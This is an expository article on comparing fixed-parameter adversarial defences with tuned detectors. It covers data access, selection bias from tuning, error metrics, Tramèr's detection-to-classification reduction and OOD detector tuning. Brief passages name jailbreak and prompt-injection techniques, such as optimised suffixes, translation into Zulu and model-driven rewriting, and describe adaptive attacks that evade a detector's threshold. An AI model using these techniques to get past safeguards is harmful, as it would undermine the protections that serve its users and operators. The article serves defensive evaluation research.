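# Fair comparison of fixed-parameter adversarial defences and tuned detectors

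## Fixed-parameter defences, tuned detectors and the data each may use

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model handles it wrongly, such as a photograph of a dog that a classifier labels a cat, or a request that gets a chatbot to write what it would normally refuse. Two kinds of defence against these inputs often appear in the same results table. A fixed-parameter defence uses the same constants for every attack and every deployment, and its user needs no sample data to set it up. A tuned detector flags suspicious inputs, and its designer has chosen its threshold, features, reference data or ensemble members by looking at results on sample data.

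Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, include a table comparing their fixed-parameter defence with a tuned detector. Their defence filters a photograph by overwriting about a hundred randomly chosen pixels with the values of near neighbours and smoothing the picture with a denoising step, then passes it to an unmodified classifier. The filter has three constants, which they kept the same for all attacks. The detector is feature squeezing, which Xu, Evans and Qi introduced in *Feature Squeezing* (2017). It compares the classifier's output on a picture with its outputs on simplified copies and rejects the picture if the outputs differ too much. The version in the table is an ensemble of three simplifications, which Xu and colleagues had picked because it gave the best detection across the attacks they tested.

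| Attack | Pixel deflection, one setting | Feature squeezing, best ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step along the model's gradient) | 76.9% | 43.4% |
| IGSM (the same step, repeated) | 92.7% | 64.4% |
| DeepFool (searches for the smallest change that works) | 94.8% | 78.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner (optimises for a small, effective change) | 98.1% | 91.5% |

The two columns measure different things, so the constants' wide lead does not show that they work better. The filter's figure is the share of attacked pictures that the classifier labels correctly again after filtering. The detector's four figures are identical to detection rates that Xu and colleagues had already published, so they give the share of successful attacks that the detector flags, without correcting the label. The Carlini–Wagner entry is the lower of two rates that Xu and colleagues report for that version of the attack; the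 other, for a different target class, is 100%. The classifiers also differ, with ResNet-50 used for the filter and the smaller MobileNet for the detector.

Prakash and colleagues chose the filter's constants by a search on 300 images that they kept apart from the test images. They note that the best setting for one attack may not be the best for another, which they could hardly have known without trying attacks. The filter is therefore a fixed-parameter defence when it is used, although its parameters were tuned during design.

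### Adversarial inputs in pictures and in text

Adversarial examples for image classifiers have an exact definition. In the notation of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), an attacker takes a picture x whose true class is y and adds a perturbation δ so that the classifier f gives the wrong class, f(x + δ) ≠ y. The perturbation usually has a size limit, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, to keep the change hard to see. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) uses ε = 4/255 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so no colour value changes by more than 4 on a scale of 255.

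Attacks on language models have no such limit. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its safety training would otherwise make it refuse, and its wording can differ from the plain request as much as the attacker likes. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) test detectors on twelve attack families, each a group of attacks produced by the same method. Some append an optimised string of characters to the request. Others translate it into Zulu, break it into harmless-looking parts, or have a second language model rewrite it until it works. A related attack, prompt injection, plants instructions in a document or web page that an AI agent will read during a task.

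### How each kind of defence works

Carlini and colleagues sort image defences into three approaches: training the classifier to resist attacks, detecting and rejecting attacked images, and purifying the input before classifying it. Most fixed-parameter image defences purify the input. The simplest apply a transformation, such as a blur, a small rotation or a reduction in the number of colours, that is meant to disrupt the attacker's perturbation more than the image's content. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), a study of nine defences, separates fixed transformations from random ones. Pixel deflection is random in this sense because its choice of pixels changes from run to run, although its constants stay the same.

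A defender can also add voting, which classifies several altered copies of the input and combines the answers into one label, without flagging the input as adversarial. When Prakash and colleagues took the majority answer over ten random runs of their filter, accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack rose from 92.7% to 98.0%, while under IGSM it stayed at 83.7%. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) examines a much larger ensemble, which has 72 transformations with a separate classifier trained for each, and combines their outputs by rules that include a majority vote and an average of the predicted probabilities.

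A detector has different parts. It needs a score, a threshold, and a combination rule if there are several scores. In feature squeezing the classifier outputs a list of probabilities g(x), one for each class, and the score is the L1 distance between two such lists, the sum of the absolute differences:

score(x) = ‖g(x) − g(squeezed x)‖₁

The score lies between 0 and 2. Suppose there are only two classes, and the classifier gives them 0.9 and 0.1 on the original picture but 0.2 and 0.8 on a blurred copy. The score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. Xu and colleagues use a threshold of 1.2128 for ImageNet, so their detector would reject this picture. With several squeezers, they keep the largest score because they assume that different squeezers undo different attacks. They acknowledge that this rule has a drawback, since on a harmless picture it keeps the score of whichever squeezer changed the prediction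 most.

In the general form given by Tehabsim and colleagues, a detector computes a score s(x; R), where R is its reference data, such as example prompts with which it compares the input x. The operator chooses a tolerable false-alarm rate α and sets the threshold τ to the (1 − α) quantile of the scores on a second set, C, of harmless inputs. The detector flags x whenever s(x; R) > τ. With 1,000 harmless prompts and α = 0.01, about ten of them score above τ. This procedure, called benign calibration, needs no attacks, but the reference data may still contain many. One detector in their study, MTK, compares each prompt with 800 harmless and 800 malicious examples, so its scores depend on attacks even when its threshold is set from harmless prompts alone.

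### Four levels of access to data

The older literature divides detectors into two categories. According to *MEAD* (2022), a framework for testing detectors, supervised detectors can use knowledge of the attacker's procedure, and unsupervised ones see only clean data in training. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (2025) describes a typical supervised design, the Mahalanobis detector. At each layer, it measures how far an input's internal features lie from those typical of each class. A logistic regression trained on clean and attacked inputs then combines these distances into one decision. Four levels of access work better than two categories for comparing defences, because a designer makes several choices and each can rest on different data.

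A detector's threshold can be set without any data. *Cross-Layer Strategic Ensemble Defense Against Adversarial Examples* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2019) includes a detector that flags an image when its L1 score exceeds 1.5, a threshold chosen from the range of the scale. "Training-free" is a weaker claim, because a detector that needs no training may still need tuning. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) compares its detector with two rivals in a "no-training setting", but the detector has three hyperparameters, and the best value of one of them varies from model to model.

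*Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses only benign data to set the threshold for its jailbreak detector, which covers models that read both images and text. It scores about 100 safe items and sets the threshold at the 90th percentile, then repeats the procedure for every rival. About 10% of safe items therefore score above the threshold, whereas Xu and colleagues aim for 5%.

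Some detectors rely on example attacks, either to set their thresholds or for training. *AlignTree* (2025), a jailbreak filter, picks its threshold by an F-beta score, which weighs precision (the share of alarms that are real attacks) against recall (the share of attacks that raise an alarm). Computing either requires labelled attacks. The detectors built for *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test of prompt-injection detectors, get their thresholds in a similar way from a validation set. The same test also runs other people's detectors at the thresholds they came with. The tester sets no threshold for these, but their makers trained them on whatever attacks they had.

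**The tested attack families themselves.** The ensemble in the 2018 table belongs at this level because Xu and colleagues chose its members by their detection rates on the same attacks they then reported, although its threshold came from harmless pictures. A detector can also belong here because its training data includes the tested attack families, sometimes without the tester knowing. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) measures the overlap between one prompt-injection detector's published training data and the benchmark on which others had praised it.

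Papers sometimes misstate which data a rival method uses. Wei and colleagues cite feature squeezing as a method that sets its threshold on adversarial examples. An earlier paper on the method, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), did choose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on a mixture of clean and attacked images. The later feature squeezing paper dropped this, arguing that real traffic is mostly harmless and a detector with many false alarms would be useless.

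### Two meanings of "held-out"

A paper that reports results on "held-out attacks" may mean only that the designer did not train on those attacks, even though they were used to make some other choice about the defence. For example, *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) trains small classifiers on a language model's internal activations and uses a held-out 20% of the training data to decide which layer of the model to read. Attacks that inform any choice about a defence are tuning attacks, even if the defence was not trained on them.

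In the stronger sense, the attacks are withheld, meaning that nobody used them or any others from the same family before the final test. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) withholds a family of network intrusions and then counts how much of that family the detector catches. Tehabsim and colleagues do the same for one of their detectors, choosing its layer using only the reference prompts and keeping the jailbreaks for the evaluation.

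A random split of the examples is not enough to withhold an attack family. Xu and colleagues split their pictures evenly between a training set and a validation set, but both sets contain the same attack methods. The study of prompt-injection probes also tests on whole applications that were missing from training, such as travel booking after training on banking and Slack. This is a different experiment from withholding an attack family.

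Knowledge of how a detector works can influence the benchmark used to test it, even when no data is shared. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports a perfect score for two prompt-injection detectors but acknowledges that the score was not "a held-out number in the strict sense", because whoever built the benchmark knew what the detectors measure.

### Counting errors

Suppose a detector screens 200 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs.

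| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Harmless inputs | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 150/200 = 75%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, here 10/1,000 = 1%. Both depend on the threshold, and a threshold together with its error rates is called an operating point. Wei and colleagues' detector flags 84.3% of attacks and 10% of harmless pictures at a fixed threshold of 1.5, and 96.6% of attacks and 59% of harmless pictures at 0.5. A low FPR is especially important because harmless inputs usually far outnumber attacks. With 100,000 harmless inputs instead of 1,000, the detector in the example would raise 1,000 false alarms while correctly flagging 150 attacks.

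AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. A detector with a high AUROC can still be useless at a low FPR. If every attack scores above 95% of harmless inputs but below the remaining 5%, the AUROC is 0.95, yet the detector catches nothing at an FPR of 1%. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore want the TPR reported for each attack family at a stated low FPR, with AUROC as a supplement.

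The attack success rate describes the same events from the attacker's side. If 40 of the 50 attacks that got through also fool the model, the rate is 40/200 = 20% of all attack inputs, which is how Wei and colleagues calculate it. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) instead takes the malicious files that a detector caught unaltered and measures the share that the attacker can then alter to evade it. Each detector catches a different set of files at its own threshold, so the paper uses only the files that every detector under comparison had caught.

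Defences make errors on harmless inputs, and the kind of error depends on the defence. A detector raises false alarms. Feature squeezing flagged 8.33% of harmless ImageNet pictures, although its threshold was set to flag 5%. A filter lowers accuracy. Pixel deflection made the classifier get wrong 1.7% of the clean pictures it had previously got right, and when Prakash and colleagues used 10,000 pixel swaps instead of 100, accuracy on clean pictures fell from about 98% to 80%. A language-model safeguard refuses requests it should have answered. To put repairs and alarms on one scale, Wei and colleagues add the percentage of attacks a defence repairs to the percentage it only flags. Their transformation ensemble scores 83.5% (72.7% repaired, 10.8% flagged) and flags 3% of harmless pictures. With a threshold set on attacks, the same three transformations score 80.6%, all from flagging, and flag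 3.6% of harmless pictures.

### What the attacker knows

All these figures also depend on whether the attacker has prepared for the defence. A static attack takes no account of the defence. In *PIDS-Bench*, for example, the attacker draws prompts from a fixed set of strategies and gets no feedback from the detector. An adaptive attacker designs or optimises the attack against the defence being tested. Against feature squeezing, this means finding a picture that fools the classifier and keeps the score under the threshold.

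The common labels for attackers describe their access to the model. Fenaux and colleagues distinguish white-box attackers, who have the model's parameters, from black-box attackers, who can only query it, and from transfer attackers, who practise on a substitute model. A white-box attacker can still be static. The attacks on pixel deflection, for example, used the classifier's weights but did not account for the filter in front of it. Both columns of the 2018 table come from static attacks.

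Researchers disagree about whether unequal access to attacks makes the comparison unfair. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) says that its filters assume no prior knowledge of the attacks, and considers this a disadvantage against a rival trained on attacked images. *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks* (2022) goes further and warns that supervised results give "a false sense of security", since in practice no defender can anticipate the attacker's algorithm. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review, acknowledges that supervised detectors do better on known attacks but still recommends work on unsupervised ones. The opposite view is that detectors are meant to learn from attacks, so a test that forbids this is testing a different device. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) applies this idea in a safeguard that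 flags unfamiliar prompts as possible jailbreaks and then trains on the ones it has caught.

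## How much a choice made on sample attacks can inflate a result

A designer who tries many versions of a detector on the same attacks and reports the best result will usually report too high a figure, even if each measurement was sound. According to *BRIDGE* (2026), a paper on deciding when to accept an updated model, the validation score of one model fixed in advance is unbiased, whereas the score of the best of many candidates is the highest of many noisy scores. Statisticians call the excess selection bias, or the winner's curse. The score of a fixed-parameter defence tested only once doesn't have this bias, so the comparison favours the tuned detector regardless of how well it catches attacks.

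### The best of fifty equal detectors

Suppose a designer has 50 candidate detectors, each of which truly catches 80% of attacks, and measures all of them on 100 attacks. The standard error of each measured rate is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. Most candidates will score between 76% and 84%, but a few of the 50 will score well outside that range, and the designer keeps the one with the highest score.

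If the candidates' errors are independent and roughly normal, the best of K candidates scores on average S(K) standard errors above its true rate, where S(K) is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, use an approximation for it:

S(K) ≈ Φ⁻¹((K − α) / (K − 2α + 1))

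Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the normal curve, and α is a constant that they set to 0.5 to be on the safe side. For K = 50 the formula gives Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33, slightly more than the exact value of about 2.25. Using the exact value, the winner should score about 80 + 2.25 × 4 = 89%. But it is no better than the other 49, and would catch 80% of new attacks of the same kind. A fixed-parameter defence that also stops 80% of attacks, measured once, would on average score nine points lower than the winner.

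With 1,000 attacks, the standard error falls to 1.3 points and the winner should score about 83%. Halving the inflation takes four times as many attacks. The number of candidates matters much less. Increasing it from 50 to 500 raises the winner's expected score on 100 attacks only from 89% to 92%. De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026), in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, prove more generally that the expected inflation is at most proportional to √(ln K / n) for K candidates and n test items.

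They also prove that the bias is largest when the candidates are equally good. When one candidate is clearly better than the rest, noise rarely changes which one wins, and the bias shrinks. In the simulations in *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of randomised experiments, the bias is likewise largest in small samples and near-ties. Near-ties are common late in a search, when a designer is choosing between small variations on a version that already works. But these variations are also very similar to each other, which reduces the inflation.

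### Why similar candidates inflate less

The 89% figure assumes that the detectors fail independently of one another on each attack. Real candidates share features and training data, so they tend to miss the same attacks. If the 100 attacks happen to be easy, all 50 scores rise together, which gives no candidate an advantage and averages out over repeated samples. Only the error specific to each candidate causes selection bias. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the standard deviation of this error is √(1 − ρ) times that of the total error, and the inflation shrinks by the same factor. At ρ = 0.75 the inflation halves, so the best of the 50 detectors should score 84.5% instead of 89%.

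In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) measured how often two of 66 real image classifiers were both right or both wrong about the same ImageNet picture. On average, pairs did so 85% of the time, compared with the 62% expected from their accuracies if they made mistakes independently. For classifiers of this accuracy, that agreement corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.6. The best of fifty detectors with the same correlation would score about 86%.

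A designer who collects detectors precisely because they make different mistakes, as one does for an ensemble, gives up some of this protection.

### Searching the subsets of ten detectors

The number of possible ensembles grows quickly with the number of detectors. Ten detectors have 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 non-empty subsets, and each subset is a different ensemble even if the rule for combining the scores stays the same. The subsets overlap, so their scores are correlated, but the designer rarely knows how strongly. A uniform bound doesn't require this knowledge because it holds for all candidates at once, whatever their correlations.

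The bound takes two steps. For one detector, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the measured rate differs from the true rate by t or more to at most 2·exp(−2nt²). The probability that at least one of K detectors is off by that much cannot exceed the sum of the K separate probabilities, which is at most 2K·exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for t gives

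t = √( ln(2K/δ) / (2n) )

For K = 1,023, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is ln(40,920) = 10.6 and t = √0.0053 = 0.073. With 95% confidence, the measured TPR of every subset is within about 7 percentage points of its true rate, including the one the designer picks. For a single detector chosen in advance, the same formula gives 4.3 points, so the search adds three points of uncertainty.

The bound grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates, so it stays small for 1,023 candidates, but tuning can create far more. If the designer also tries 20 thresholds for each detector, every detector is either absent or set to one of 20 values, which gives 21¹⁰ − 1, or about 17 trillion, combinations. The bound on the same 1,000 attacks widens to 13 points. Mania and colleagues show a similar effect in ensembles. Picking one of k models chosen without looking at the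 test data leads to errors on the order of √(ln k / n), but combining k models selectively according to their test results can bias the test by as much as √(k/n). The second figure is larger because k models have about 2ᵏ subsets, and the logarithm of 2ᵏ is proportional to k.

The inflation is usually smaller than the guaranteed bound of 7 points. If the 1,023 ensembles were independent and all truly caught 80% of attacks, the winner's score on 1,000 attacks would on average be about 4 points too high. Overlapping subsets are far from independent, so the real figure should be lower still, though finding it for a particular set of detectors requires running the search and measuring the inflation. The bound covers only the TPR. The FPR needs its own sample of harmless inputs, and a threshold set on such a sample also has sampling error.

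### Separating the bias from the real gain

Tuning can also make a detector better. Suppose the true rates of the 50 candidates vary, with an average of 80% and a standard deviation of 3 points. The candidate with the highest score is then likely to be better than average as well as lucky. On average, the real share of its lead over the average candidate is the variance in true rates divided by the sum of that variance and the variance from measurement noise. With 100 attacks, the noise has a standard deviation of 4 points, so the real share is 3² / (3² + 4²) = 9/25, or 36%.

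| Candidates | Tuning attacks | Winner's measured TPR | Winner's true TPR | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All truly at 80% | 100 | 89.0% | 80.0% | 9.0 points |
| All truly at 80% | 1,000 | 82.8% | 80.0% | 2.8 points |
| Spread of 3 points around 80% | 100 | 91.2% | 84.0% | 7.2 points |
| Spread of 3 points around 80% | 1,000 | 87.3% | 86.2% | 1.1 points |

These are expected values for independent candidates under the normal approximation. In the last two rows, the larger tuning set lowers the winner's score by four points but leads to a better detector, because the choice depends more on quality and less on luck.

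Testing the detector on a fresh sample of attacks from the same distribution, used only after the choice is final, removes the bias without removing the real gain from tuning. In the third row, the detector would drop from 91% to 84%, still four points above the average candidate. The designer achieved those four points by tuning. They are a real advantage on that distribution, and a comparison should credit them to the detector.

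McLatchie and Vehtari distinguish selection bias, which inflates the winner's score, from overfitting in selection, which is the loss from picking a worse model than the best one available. In simulated regressions with 100 data points and up to 100 candidate models, the winner's score was clearly inflated when the true effects were weak, but the winner performed almost as well as the best available model. A detector with an inflated score may therefore still be good, even though the inflation is a reason to distrust the score. They also warn that bias can build up over successive choices, such as adding one variable at a time and keeping the best addition at each step. Building an ensemble member by member is the same kind of search.

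When fresh attacks are scarce, statistical methods can substitute for them. In nested cross-validation, an inner loop makes the choice and an outer loop evaluates it, although the result describes the selection procedure and not the particular detector it produces. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) corrects the uncertainty interval for the winner while allowing for any dependence between candidates. In *Valuing Winners*, however, some corrections overshot in near-ties and made the winner look worse than it was. For a test set that must be reused many times, Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) proposes allowing queries only through a differentially private algorithm, whose answers depend very little on any single test item.

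There is good evidence that this problem is modest in ordinary machine learning. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers more than a hundred Kaggle competitions, in which entrants repeatedly check their progress on one test set, and a second set, used once, decides the final ranking. Comparing the two rankings showed little sign of substantial overfitting. Mania and colleagues cite similar results for newly collected versions of the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets, on which newer models still did better than older ones.

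Tests of adversarial defences have less protection against inflated results than ImageNet or Kaggle tests do. ImageNet's validation set contains 50,000 images, so the standard error for a classifier with 76% accuracy is only 0.2 points. Prakash and colleagues chose the constants of pixel deflection on 300 images, which gives a standard error of 2.3 points at 80%. An attacker can also pick inputs to defeat a defence, which nobody does to the entries in a Kaggle competition.

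### Attackers who choose their inputs

All the calculations so far concern the gap between a sample of attacks and the population it came from. They assume that the test attacks are drawn independently from the same distribution as the tuning attacks, so the resulting bounds do not apply to attacks from a different distribution, however large n is.

A detector's measured TPR is an average over the mixture of attacks in the test, and an attacker doesn't have to use that mixture. Suppose a detector faces ten attack families in equal shares, and catches every attack from nine of them and half of those from the tenth. Its TPR is 95%, and a million fresh attacks from the same mixture would give almost exactly the same figure. But an attacker who notices the weak family and uses only that gets half the attacks through, and one who finds a single prompt that the detector misses can send it every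 time.

Reporting a separate rate for each attack family solves part of the problem, because those rates still apply if the attacker changes only the proportions of the families. However, this requires much more data. If the designer splits 1,000 attacks evenly over twelve families, each family has about 83, and a bound that covers all 1,023 subsets on all twelve families at once widens from 7 percentage points to 28. If a family is missing from the sample, the designer has no measured rate for it and can't compute a bound.

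In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) compare evaluating a defence to proving a theorem. In most of machine learning, accuracy on a held-out test set is enough, but a claim of robustness requires showing that no possible attacker can succeed. Test accuracy is an average over inputs, while robust accuracy is the average after each input has undergone its worst permitted change. No sample of prepared attacks can prove that the worst case is good, because a stronger attack may exist that nobody has tried. A fresh random sample therefore removes only one part of the possible error in a tuned detector's figure, the selection bias.

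The same limit applies to fixed-parameter defences, whose measured rates are also averages over whatever attacks the tester ran.

### Constants that someone chose after the test

A constant can also be a tuned value. Suppose researchers design a filter with three constants, try five values for each, run all 125 settings on the test attacks and publish the best setting as the default. The user never adjusts anything, so the defence appears untuned. The uniform bound for K = 125 and n = 1,000 is 6.5 points, only slightly less than the 7.3 points for the search through 1,023 ensembles. The actual inflation is probably well below this because neighbouring settings of a filter behave much alike, but the same calculation applies to searches over constants and over detectors.

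A choice can inflate the measured rate only if the results influenced that choice. If the authors had written down the same three values before running an attack, K would be 1 and the measured rate would be unbiased, but the published numbers would be the same. Wei and colleagues, for example, justify their threshold of 1.5 by the range of the scale, and readers have to take their word that this reasoning came before the results.

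A choice can inflate a result even without a deliberate search. Google's policy blog describes Freedman's paradox, in which an analyst looks at the data, keeps a promising subset of variables and then runs a standard significance test on them. The test is invalid because it doesn't account for the many other subsets the analyst could have kept. The post connects this with what Gelman and Loken call the "garden of the forking paths", the many analyses a researcher might have run had the data looked different. An author who tries one constant, finds the result disappointing and tries another is also letting the data guide the choice, though they may remember only two attempts.

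Reusing a published constant can also inflate a result. If the constant came from a search on the same benchmark, a new test there repeats the advantage, even though the person reusing it made no choice on attacks. Mania and colleagues make the more general point that analysts build new models with earlier test results in mind, so the models are not independent of the test data even when nobody reruns a search.

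*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks language models by people's votes between pairs of answers. A company could test several private variants of a model there and publish only the best one, an option that a competitor submitting a single model didn't have. In the paper's simulations, which cover up to 50 private variants, choosing the best variant gives the company a higher place on the leaderboard. Readers see only the published entry and can't tell how many variants were tested. Similarly, a paper that gives one set of constants may be reporting the first attempt or the fiftieth.

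Pixel deflection is a milder case, because Prakash and colleagues chose its constants on images they kept out of the test. Constants that happened to suit particular images therefore did not inflate the test figures. Those figures still include any real gain from fitting the constants to the attacks tried, as a detector's figures would.

### Checking a detector's claim against classifiers

Selection bias explains inflation of a few points, which is far too little to account for the claims made for many published detectors. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, shows how to recognise such claims without running an attack. He proves that a detector robust to all changes up to a distance ε can be used to build a classifier that is robust up to ε/2 and never rejects an input.

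A detector in his sense is a classifier that may also answer "reject". It is robust on a picture x if it labels the unaltered x correctly and, for every altered version within distance ε, either rejects it or still gives the right label. The new classifier takes a possibly altered picture x̂ and proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the detector on x̂. If the detector gives a label, the classifier returns that label.
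2. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all pictures within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns its label.
3. If there is no such picture, it guesses.

Suppose the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to reach x̂. The search in step 2 always finds a picture, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. Any other picture x′ it finds is also within ε/2 of x̂, so by the triangle inequality x′ is within ε of x. The detector is robust at that distance, so if it accepts x′ it labels x′ correctly. The distance halves because the attacker's change and the search each account for up to ε/2. Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

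The construction is too slow to use in practice because step 2 searches every picture in a region, which is an intractable optimisation problem for a neural network. Tramèr argues that the resulting classifier's existence is still informative about the detector, because the construction needs no more training data than the detector did, and the available evidence suggests that data, rather than computing power, limits robust classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, classifiers trained on attacked images already reach 100% robust accuracy on the training set, and their errors occur on new pictures. He does not prove that unlimited computation would not help, so the reduction gives a reason to suspect a claim but cannot refute it by itself.

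Applying the reduction starts with converting the detector's published error rates into a robust accuracy. A cautious lower bound is 100% minus the sum of the false-positive rate, the share of attacks missed and the classifier's ordinary error rate. One CIFAR-10 detector had a false-positive rate of 20%, missed 19% of attacks and used a classifier that was wrong on 5% of clean pictures. These figures give a robust accuracy of at least 100 − 20 − 19 − 5 = 56% for changes up to 4 in ℓ2 distance, the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. The reduction then implies a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at a distance of 2, where the best classifier that Tramèr knew of reached 10%. Therefore, either the detector was a very large but unreported advance in robust classification, or the attacks used to test it were too weak.

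Tramèr repeated the exercise for 14 published detectors, and for 12 of them the claims implied classifiers much more robust than the best then available. For feature squeezing, one of the 12, the ImageNet results imply at least 67% robust accuracy at a distance of 0.5, compared with 54% for the reference classifier. Most of the 14 had been tested only against static attacks, and Tramèr reads their detection rates as estimates of the worst case. The reduction does not contradict a paper that claims only that its detector catches the attacks it was tested on.

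Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 yields a slow detector that is robust at ε, though this detector may reject many clean pictures. Certified defences, which have mathematical guarantees, closely match the predicted factor of two. One certified classifier reaches 39% at a distance of 4/255, measured as the largest change to any colour value, and a certified detector reaches 37% at 8/255. Testing a detector and a filter that restores the correct label at the same distance is therefore harder on the filter, because its task is about as hard as detection at twice that distance.

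The proof works for any measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Tramèr points out that it doesn't extend to adversarial patches, small areas that an attacker may repaint at will, because the usual measure of their size doesn't obey the inequality. The proof doesn't cover jailbreaks either. They have no ε to halve, so an implausible claim about a jailbreak detector can't be checked against a classifier result.

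## Side-by-side comparisons on a fixed set of attacks

Most published comparisons run every defence on the same prepared inputs and put the results in one table, but the defences often don't get the same tuning data. Researchers in out-of-distribution (OOD) detection argued about this early. An OOD input comes from a different source than the classifier's training data, such as a photo of a house number given to a classifier of animals and vehicles. Such inputs can arise without an attacker, but an OOD detector has the same parts as an attack detector: a score, a threshold and settings that someone has to choose.

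### Tuning on the data the detector will face

*Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani, 2019) describes how the leading out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors of the time were tuned. ODIN shifts each picture slightly in the direction that makes the classifier more confident, which tends to raise confidence more for familiar pictures than for unfamiliar ones. It has two settings, the size of the shift and a temperature that softens the classifier's probabilities. Its designers tuned both on samples from the same OOD dataset they then tested on, separately for every pair of datasets. Lee and colleagues tuned the Mahalanobis detector in the same way, but suggested that users without OOD samples could tune on adversarial examples made from familiar pictures. Techapanurak and colleagues object that the strength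 of those adversarial examples is itself a setting that someone must choose.

Shafaei and colleagues proposed a "less biased" evaluation to replace tuning on the test source. It needs one set of familiar pictures and several OOD datasets:

1. The tester picks one OOD dataset and tunes the detector on it.
2. The tester runs the tuned detector on each of the other OOD datasets and averages the results.
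3. The tester repeats both steps with every other dataset as the tuning set.

This gives one average for each tuning set. If the averages differ widely, the detector's performance depends on whether its designer happened to tune on suitable data.

Techapanurak and colleagues ran both kinds of evaluation on their own detector, which has no settings to tune. It measures the angle between a picture's internal features and the direction that represents each class, and treats the picture as unfamiliar if the angle to even the closest class is large. When they tuned the Mahalanobis detector on samples from the test source, it had the higher AUROC in 9 of 18 dataset pairs with Wide ResNet, one of their two networks, by up to 2.6 points. Under the less biased evaluation, their detector was consistently ahead. The average AUROCs of the Mahalanobis detector and ODIN varied greatly with the tuning set.

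No single tuning set was best for the Mahalanobis detector. It was best at recognising small photographs from TinyImageNet as unfamiliar after tuning on other photographs or random noise, but best at recognising the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST after tuning on handwritten digits or printed letters. A designer would need to know what inputs the detector will receive to choose the tuning set well.

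The detector without settings was also designed partly through experiments on OOD data. It multiplies the cosines by a scale factor during training, and the results depend heavily on this factor. In an ablation test with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, a fixed factor of 32 gave an AUROC of 96.5, and a factor of 128 gave 62.0. With CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, 128 was the better of the two. Techapanurak and colleagues removed the setting by having the network predict the factor for each picture. They report finding this solution, and two other design details, by trying alternatives. The changed network also classifies familiar pictures less accurately. On CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 78.5%, a loss that a user can avoid only by running a second, unchanged network for classification.

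### Tuning without any given OOD data

The problem was still open in February 2026, when Mondal, Xie and colleagues showed in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* that changing the tuning set can change which of several recent detectors ranks first. They propose tuning on the classifier's own training data. They remove some classes at random, train a new copy of the network on the rest, and treat the removed classes as OOD data for that copy. They repeat this with different classes, search for the detector settings that work best on average, and use those settings with the original network. For CIFAR-10, this meant training 50 extra networks.

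The paper compared this method with two substitutes for OOD data that are easier to obtain, images of random noise and adversarially altered training images. The table gives the AUROC of five detectors for a CIFAR-100 classifier, averaged over six test datasets.

| Detector | Number of settings | Tuned on noise | Tuned on adversarial pictures | Tuned on removed classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 1 | 81.5 | 81.5 | 81.6 |
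| ASH | 1 | 79.1 | 79.2 | 79.0 |
| ReAct | 1 | 76.8 | 79.2 | 80.7 |
| VRA | 3 | 68.7 | 79.1 | 80.8 |
| PLF | 7 | 67.6 | 80.1 | 80.9 |

The choice of tuning data hardly affects KNN, which measures the distance to the nearest training images and has only one parameter to set, the number of neighbours. PLF, which reshapes the network's features with a seven-parameter function, is much more sensitive to this choice. It comes last after tuning on noise and second after tuning on removed classes. Mondal and colleagues suggest that detectors with more parameters overfit to the artificial tuning data. KNN has a higher average than PLF in all three columns, so PLF's flexibility did not give it an advantage here.

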